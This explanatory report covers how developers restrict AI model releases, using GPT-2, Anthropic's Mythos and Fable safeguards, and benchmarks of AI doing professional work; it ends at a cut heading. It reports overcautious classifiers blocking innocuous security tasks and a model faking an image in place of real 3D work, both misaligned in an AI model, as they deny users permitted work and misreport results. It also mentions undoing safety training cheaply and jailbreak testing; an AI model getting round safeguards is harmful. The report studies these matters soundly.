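# Restricting Powerful AI Models: Usefulness, Hazard and the Replacement of Human Work

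## Ways to restrict an AI model, from closed to open

A company that has trained a powerful AI model has to decide who may use it. The model might do valuable work for millions of people, such as writing software or answering medical questions, but it might also help a few of them do serious harm. The company can keep the model for its own staff, supply it to chosen organisations, sell it to anyone who signs up, or publish it for anyone to download. Anthropic, for example, supplied Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in spring 2026, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

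The hardest cases concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some writers include danger in the definition. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adopts an existing definition of a frontier model as one that could plausibly have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The first definition is more useful for thinking about restriction because it leaves open whether a given model is dangerous.

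Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. The developer also holds the training data, the code and the results of its own tests. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides all of these into three groups that overlap considerably: the model itself, components that help outsiders judge its risks, and components that help them rebuild it. A developer can release some components and keep the rest, so the words "open" and "closed" describe little of the decision.

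### The release gradient

Solaiman looked at generative AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and placed them on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access (a web page or chat window), access through an API (an interface through which other software sends the model requests), downloadable, and fully open. Staged release is really a path through the other levels. Without it, and with limited access shown separately from general availability, the steps look like this:

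| Form of release | What outsiders get | Example | Control the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, or a description | DeepMind's Gopher, when announced | None |
| Limited access | Use of the model, for approved users | GPT-3 in its first form | Some secrecy; users can share logins |
| General availability through an interface | Use of the model, for anyone within the terms | ChatGPT | The choice of each user |
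| Downloadable weights | A copy of the model | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Monitoring, updates and withdrawal |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community | Any remaining hold over rebuilding the model |

Developers lose the most control over a model when they let users download it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that a developer who keeps a model on its own servers can block particular users, cap the number of requests, filter outputs or remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. They considered these measures largely unenforceable for open-source models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, makes the same distinction and calls the release of a downloadable model irreversible, because users can copy, alter and pass on the file without the developer's knowledge. Users can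 also remove the model's safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing.

Developers can also lose control of a model earlier than they intended. Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman considered it unreliable to limit downloads to approved researchers because they tend to share files with colleagues, though the limit still makes wider access somewhat harder.

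Price and hardware also restrict access to models, even when their developers have released them openly. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own hardware required at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 without the servers. Most people could use the model only through a company that hosted it and charged by the amount of text.

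One argument against keeping every model closed is that it lets a few rich companies decide what a widely useful technology does and for whom. Outsiders also cannot properly audit a closed model. Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly toward the open end of the range, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Caution might explain this pattern, but companies also withhold components to protect trade secrets and stay ahead of competitors, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which motive applies.

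### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the main argument for not releasing a model for download. A model is both information, a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool. Controlling only the information is a crude way to prevent misuse, because anyone who knows enough to use the model for good purposes also knows enough to use it for bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Microsoft published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users who found a substitute for that code online could generate all of the model's replies, including the offensive ones, while other users could generate none.

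Under structured access, the developer keeps the model file but lets others use the model, much as a laboratory that prints DNA to order can screen each order and keep the printer. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what purposes and how much. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own copy, for instance by training a new model on its outputs. Without them, a user could remove the use controls. Use controls can be fine-grained. Under its early rules for GPT-3, OpenAI treated extracting keywords from a passage as generally safe, banned spam, and judged social-media posts case by case.

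One obvious objection is that these restrictions put the developer in charge. Shevlane answered that publishing a model lets each user use it but gives them no say over how others do, and that people who already have power often gain most from a freely available tool. An employee, for example, cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. This answer weakens the claim that open release spreads power by itself, but it does not show that the developer should decide who gets access. Shevlane proposed that governments or independent bodies set the terms of access.

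### Who, what and when

Developers can limit who gets a model by vetting customers, what it will do for them with filters, refusals and caps on use, and when they get it by delaying release. They can combine these restrictions. For example, a company could give vetted security teams a less restricted version some months before offering everyone a version that refuses to help break into computer systems.

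"Staged release" means widening access in steps, with a check before each one. The term now covers several of these mixtures. In 2019 it meant publishing the weights of smaller, weaker models first. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that for models available only through an API, the term now loosely means starting with a narrow release and fixing what goes wrong. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) used it to describe moving from research papers to an API to downloadable weights.

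The forum post is also sceptical of releasing models in stages. If a developer tests thoroughly before release, leaves a margin for error and watches for misuse afterwards, stages add little, particularly when each new model is only slightly better than the last. They matter more where testing is poor, or where a small gain in ability could make catastrophic misuse possible. The post considered the companies' testing poor at the time and expected small gains to become that dangerous later.

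### Restricting a release and pausing training

All these choices concern a model that already exists, whereas a pause in training concerns whether to build a more capable one. Toh and Jain similarly distinguish how capable a system may become from who may obtain a given capability. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) also advises developers to make go/no-go decisions at the major stages of both development and deployment. It repeats the advice of NIST, the US standards agency, that development and deployment should both stop when a system presents unacceptable risks.

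A company can keep its newest model off the market while it trains the next, so that its capability keeps rising out of public view, or it can stop training and keep selling the models it has. An argument for restricting release is therefore not automatically an argument for restricting training, or vice versa. Keeping a model inside the company largely prevents misuse by strangers, unless the model is stolen. But if the developer cannot control the model, its own staff are exposed to that danger as soon as they start using it.

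### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI made an early and much-discussed attempt at restriction with GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, although a good sample took a few tries and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce abusive or faked social-media posts, and generate spam and phishing messages.

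OpenAI held back the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and the smallest version of the model, with 124 million parameters. The company called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure it had chosen correctly. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. It did not propose stopping the research itself, which it thought nobody could control without slowing AI as a whole.

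OpenAI moved from withholding the model to a staged release in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during this time four research institutions studied the model under negotiated agreements, and OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse.

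Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. However, a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

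Outsiders took about six months to replicate GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, with no earlier experience of language modelling, published theirs that month. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied, and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most test datasets. They argued that delaying release only works if a model is hard to rebuild, and that defenders need large models to detect machine-written text. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI finished its staged release mainly to provide a complete test case.

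OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. This is only weak evidence that the delay prevented anything, because an equivalent of the full model had been public since August and OpenAI saw no misuse of that model either. GPT-2 was probably less hazardous than OpenAI feared, though OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring could miss skilled criminal groups and governments. Early forum talk about misuse had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed much of it to media attention around the announcement.

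Researchers were divided from the start. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. In August Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging had not been very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent. Shevlane later criticised staging itself, arguing that a smaller model is worse at everything, so withholding the larger ones held back good uses along with bad.

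*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed keeping early testing but having a neutral board choose the testers, who might otherwise fear losing their access if they published unflattering results. GPT-2 itself never became fully open. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) quotes Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students, as saying that OpenAI never released the training data or training code. The students' substitute dataset became a standard resource for researchers.

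### Three grounds for restriction

OpenAI's reason for restricting its model in 2019 was misuse, in which people use a model to do harm. A second reason is loss of control, in which the model acts in ways its developer did not intend and cannot reliably stop. The third is displacement, in which people lose jobs, hours or wages because their tasks move to machines. Barrett and colleagues include all three among the risks of general-purpose models.

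One model can raise more than one of these concerns. Anthropic said it limited Mythos because the model was skilled at attacking software, but Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should not treat the case as only one of misuse.

Different reasons for restricting a model also call for different restrictions. Vetting users can reduce misuse, because that harm depends on who is using the model. It does much less about loss of control, which can happen with an honest user or inside the company. It hardly helps against job displacement, since that harm comes from respectable customers using the model as intended, for work they would otherwise pay people to do. O'Brien and colleagues mention job loss in critical industries as a harm that may take time to appear after release. But neither OpenAI in 2019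 nor Anthropic in 2026 gave job loss as its reason for holding a model back. A restriction meant to protect jobs would have to limit the useful work the model does.

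## How the same ability makes a model useful and dangerous

A dual-use capability is an ability that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. An honest user and a malicious one may send the same request and need the same answer, and differ only in what they do with it. This makes a dual-use capability harder to deal with than separate useful and harmful abilities. If a model translated well but also gave out recipes for poison, its developer could train it to refuse the recipes and leave the translation alone.

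Dual use comes in degrees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview sorts risky cybersecurity requests into three classes. "Prohibited" uses, such as making a computer worm, very rarely have an honest purpose. "High-risk dual use" covers requests that have some honest purposes but could cause significant harm, such as writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Plain "dual use" covers requests that are usually honest but could still do harm, such as looking for these flaws.

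Most security flaws are programming mistakes that give an outsider some power over the program. To repair software, a programmer works out what the code does, finds where that differs from what its author intended, and changes it without breaking anything else. An attacker also has to find such a difference, but exploits it instead of fixing it. Anthropic called the model's strength in security a direct result of its ability to understand and modify complex software. Even writing exploits has a legitimate use, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so maintainers don't waste time investigating a false report.

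### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview inside the company on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage internal systems. The company announced the model on 7 April. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic had already revealed some of the news by accidentally exposing a draft blog post, which warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

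The new model did better than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, on nearly every kind of work the company tested:

| Test | Kind of task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software engineering problems | 93.9% | 80.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder problems of the same kind | 77.8% | 53.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 82% | 65.4% |
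| OSWorld | Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | 79.6% | 72.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.5% | 91.3% |
| USAMO 2026 | Proofs from a US mathematics olympiad | 97.6% | 42.3% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known flaws in open-source software | 83% | 67% |

The coding and security scores rose together, which could mean that improving one skill improves the other. But the mathematics score rose even more, so a general improvement in reasoning could explain the results equally well.

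The change was greater in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a later version of the test. However, Anthropic had removed some of the browser's usual defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws.

Anthropic also ran the model on software in everyday use. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of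 the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Developers had fixed these OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

Anthropic gave these abilities as the main reason for not making the model generally available. The company wrote in its system card that the skills that made the model valuable for defence could also speed up attacks if everyone had them. It added in a footnote that its safety framework had not required the decision.

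### Project Glasswing

Anthropic supplied the model to defenders first, through its Project Glasswing programme. The launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

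Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million that it generated. Anthropic monitored partners' requests using its three classes but did not block any, so that partners could do the high-risk work of testing their own defences.

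The terms allowed partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. It was also Anthropic's best model for ordinary programming, mathematics and research, so the restriction withheld those abilities from the public along with the ability to attack software. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms,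 checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated.

Repairs came much more slowly. Maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The delay favors attackers, who can exploit a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while defenders gain nothing until someone has written a repair and users have installed it.

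### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated attack on a company's network, a 32-step exercise that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished the same exercise in six of ten attempts. The newer version also solved a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

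These results have limits. The simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it could attack a well-defended system. Other outside testers, whose results Anthropic included in its system card, found that the model could not discover any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software. The model outperformed its rivals on long sequences of steps but was roughly level with them on AISI's shorter, isolated exercises, as UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out.

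### The charge that the warning was marketing

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising the product's power. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic had a fair reason for some of this secrecy, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But the secrecy also made the company's biggest numbers hard to check.

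About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity (2026) checked what he could of its results in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Anthropic by then counted 26,153 findings, but its public ledger listed only 2,736 of them. The ledger marked 202 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Among the flaws that had both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe.

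The severity ratings are the most damaging part of this, because Anthropic's early announcements emphasised how many serious flaws the model had found. The low number of repairs is weaker evidence against the model, because people had to check the findings first and Anthropic had not yet reported most of them to anyone who could repair the flaws. Garrity himself considered such tools very valuable for finding flaws.

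*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates finding security flaws from exploiting them. Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch found that claims that the two models were equally good often relied on comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

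Epoch found much less evidence of a leap in finding flaws. Serious flaws published by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had just offered these organisations up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. The company AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, received five findings from Mythos. By Garrity's account, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real flaw, which Epoch described as low-severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

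Schneier was therefore probably right that people exaggerated the model's lead in finding flaws, but the case for restriction rested at least as much on exploits, where the improvement was large. Epoch concluded that the danger was not just hype, and that wide access to these abilities would force defenders to fix flaws much faster.

A hardware shortage may have influenced Anthropic's decision in April to limit the release. BEP Research, a newsletter, argued that it was the main reason, because Anthropic couldn't serve such a costly model to everyone. Hardware was certainly scarce in June, when Anthropic released a cheaper model of the same class and planned to drop it from subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough capacity. But the restriction that lasted was about dangerous uses, and a shortage would not explain why Anthropic went on blocking particular subjects for users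 who were paying full price.

### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had the safeguards lifted in some areas, was for trusted partners. For either one, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million that it generated, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

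Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that examine requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos.

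In tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive security tasks. Anthropic also invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought that ruling out such methods completely was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. It therefore began keeping all requests to both models, and the answers, for 30 days.

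Biology raised the same problem as cybersecurity. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Models of this class did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, even though its scientists said Mythos had made parts of their drug design about ten times faster.

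Under this arrangement, a user who wants an accounting program or a contract summary can have the strongest model without getting its help in attacking software. The classifier separates subjects well but purposes badly, because it can assess the request but not what the user will do with the answer. Security work suffers most, since defenders write about the same things as attackers. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that Fable rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

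The 5% average doesn't show how much the effect varies between users. An accountant might never notice the safeguards, while a security engineer could run into them all day. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was deliberately conservative at launch and that Fable would refuse some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Axios also reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI was already vetting security researchers for similar access to its own models.

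Blocked users lost less than they would have from an outright refusal, because they still got an answer from Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best public model until that day. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the safeguards overeager but noted that nobody had to use Fable and that Opus 4.8 was still available on the same terms as before.

### The current versions

Anthropic has kept the two forms since then, apart from an interruption when the US government imposed export controls. It released version 5.1 of both on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic said Fable 5.1 blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch, but would still block some as a precaution because the model was better at attacking software.

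The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again the same underlying model and cost $8 and $40 per million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance in ordinary use. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap would be much larger for someone who works only on the blocked subjects.

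The same page shows that models other than the top one can also have dangerous abilities. On one test of cyberattack skills, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to vetted partners, scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 is generally available, so a developer cannot contain this ability by restricting only Mythos models. As ordinary models get better at programming, they need similar safeguards.

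Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for security work (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks and confirming reported flaws. Individuals can apply for it with a government identity document, and the company aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that write exploits or test systems by attacking them with permission. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data at every level. Its safeguards may still block some permitted work by approved users.

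### A request about code of unknown ownership

Suppose someone uploads a large program without saying where it came from and asks for a list of its security flaws. The sender could be the program's author, a volunteer who maintains it, a consultant hired to test it, or someone who stole it from an employer. All four could use the same words, so the request doesn't show which of them sent it, and the most useful answer to each is the same list.

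Ownership of the code would be an imperfect test even if a developer could check it. Many researchers look for flaws in other people's software and report them for a reward, and anyone may read open-source code. It matters more whether the answer first reaches someone who will repair the flaw or someone who will exploit it. Owners do have an advantage in making repairs. Business customers using Anthropic's security tool repaired more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, which Anthropic attributed largely to customers fixing their own code.

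One way to decide is to compare the expected benefit and harm of answering all requests of this kind. Let *p* be the share that come from malicious users, *B* the average benefit of answering an honest user and *H* the average harm that an answer adds in the hands of a malicious one. Answering does more good than harm when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*.

A developer might reasonably refuse a stranger and help a vetted user who sends the same request, because vetting makes a malicious sender less likely. If one sender in 100 is malicious and a malicious use does 200 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, the expected harm of answering is about twice the expected benefit, so the developer should refuse. If vetting reduces malicious senders to one in 1,000, the expected harm falls to about a fifth of the expected benefit, and the developer should answer. These numbers are invented,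 and nobody knows the real ones. The share of malicious users would also change with the policy, because attackers would move to whichever service answered them.

A developer could also let a model give partial answers, pointing out flaws and suggesting repairs without writing an exploit. Anthropic planned something similar for general release, where it intended to block most exploit writing. Honest users would then lose the proof that a flaw is real, which Epoch considered one of Mythos Preview's main practical advantages. A thief could still use the list of flaws to find where to attack, and ask a less restricted model to write the exploits. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

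Vetting does not prove who owns the code either. Anthropic's standard approval covers work on a user's own systems and independent research that follows the programme's rules on reporting flaws, while work for clients needs separate approval. In-house teams that apply for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems permits each test in advance. Anthropic learns from these checks who the applicant is and what the applicant has promised, but a dishonest employee at an approved company could still upload stolen code and get a list of its flaws. Anthropic can look for such abuse in the requests it stores and withdraw the user's access, but by then the thief may already have used the flaws.

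## When a model can take over people's work

People who say that AI can replace workers may be making any of four claims:

1. A model can do a task, such as translating a letter.
2. A model can do a whole job, meaning all the tasks that an employer pays someone to do.
3. Employers use the model in place of people.
4. Workers end up worse off, with fewer jobs, shorter hours or lower pay.

Each claim can be true without the next. Tests of models can support only the first two, while the others depend on what companies do and what then happens to their workers.

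### Translation as an example

A model that turns a French manual into good English can do a translator's central task. A translator also asks the client what an unclear phrase means, keeps a company's vocabulary consistent across documents, notices when the original is wrong and takes responsibility for errors. A model could translate the manual well without doing these other things reliably.

Even if a model could do the whole job, clients might not give it the work. A court may require a sworn human translator, a drug company may refuse to send unpublished documents to an outside service, and a small firm may keep hiring the translator it knows.

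If clients did switch, translators could still do well, because companies might translate far more once translation became cheap and pay people to check the most important documents. But translators can lose income without losing clients, if clients use the cheap alternative to bargain down the price.

Something like this seems to have happened on Upwork, a large online freelance market. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers there from January 2021 to March 2026, before and after ChatGPT's release. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful, and demand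 moved towards cheaper freelancers.

Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites the data firm Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects, in which translation postings fell by 20% in 2025 and writing postings by 32%. Upwork's managers acknowledged that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. But postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, so a general slump may explain some of the fall in translation. The count also doesn't show whether the translators found other work.

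### Tests of professional tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do single tasks. It covers 44 occupations that account for a lot of pay and consist mostly of computer work, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. The average task would take an expert seven hours.

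For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's product with a model's, both unlabeled. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the model's product at least as good. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so the score depends partly on taste.

GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one request. It leaves out work that requires conversation with other people, a company's own software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Real workers often have to find out what the task is, and models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. A high score therefore shows that a model can do well-specified pieces of a job. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that experts could save time and money by letting a model try first, checking its work and redoing anything that was bad. A company that works this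 way still needs experts, but for fewer hours.

### Tests of whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring whole jobs. It uses 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly from experienced freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

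A model receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare this work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the model's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's.

The researchers excluded physical work, projects that require contact with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as programming the parts of a website that users don't see. Models are good at programming but may be bad at dealing with clients, so it is hard to tell if the automation rate for all remote work would be higher or lower. Employees also do things that no freelance project includes, such as training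 a new colleague or deciding which projects are worth doing.

### What the models score

Developers and research groups have since added harder or longer tests. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take people several hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on AutomationBench, another test of professional work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a test covering the fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design, finance and biology.

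| Test | What the model has to do | Earlier score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single tasks from 44 occupations | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 2.5% (best model, October 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
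| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting tasks | None given | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| GDPx | Hard tasks in high-value fields | None given | 12% (best model, early November 2026) |

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on OpenAI's test (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*) but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Some of this gap exists because the index contains much more 3D design and video. But the gap also shows that a good score on separate tasks is weak evidence that a model can finish a commission by itself.

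Newer GDPval results use a different scale. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with a rating of 1866. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, these ratings come from comparing models' work with that of other models, and human work only anchors the scale. The rating therefore shows which model is ahead, but not how often its work would match a professional's.

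The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence of recent change, because human judges still score it as a share of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%. US export controls interrupted the first round of testing after 218 projects, according to Ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026), and the center initially published a score of 16.1%.

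Better models account for only part of the rise since 2025. The center also gave the newer models better tools, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted it or the money ran out. It allowed $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. A company that wanted to replace freelancers could set up its models in the same way, so the result is just as relevant to jobs, but it is a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved.

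Most of the work was still not good enough. The center displayed three of Fable 5's products and said a client would have accepted none of them. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was misshapen. The center also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. Companies that rely on AI to check the work of AI could also accept work that people would reject.

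Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report that GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead on that test later in November. They think it is a mistake to choose what to test by its share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's impact is so uneven and many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. Their approach makes sense for tracking the progress of the best models, but GDPval's spread of ordinary occupations is more useful for estimating how many people a model could replace.

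### Measuring ability by task length

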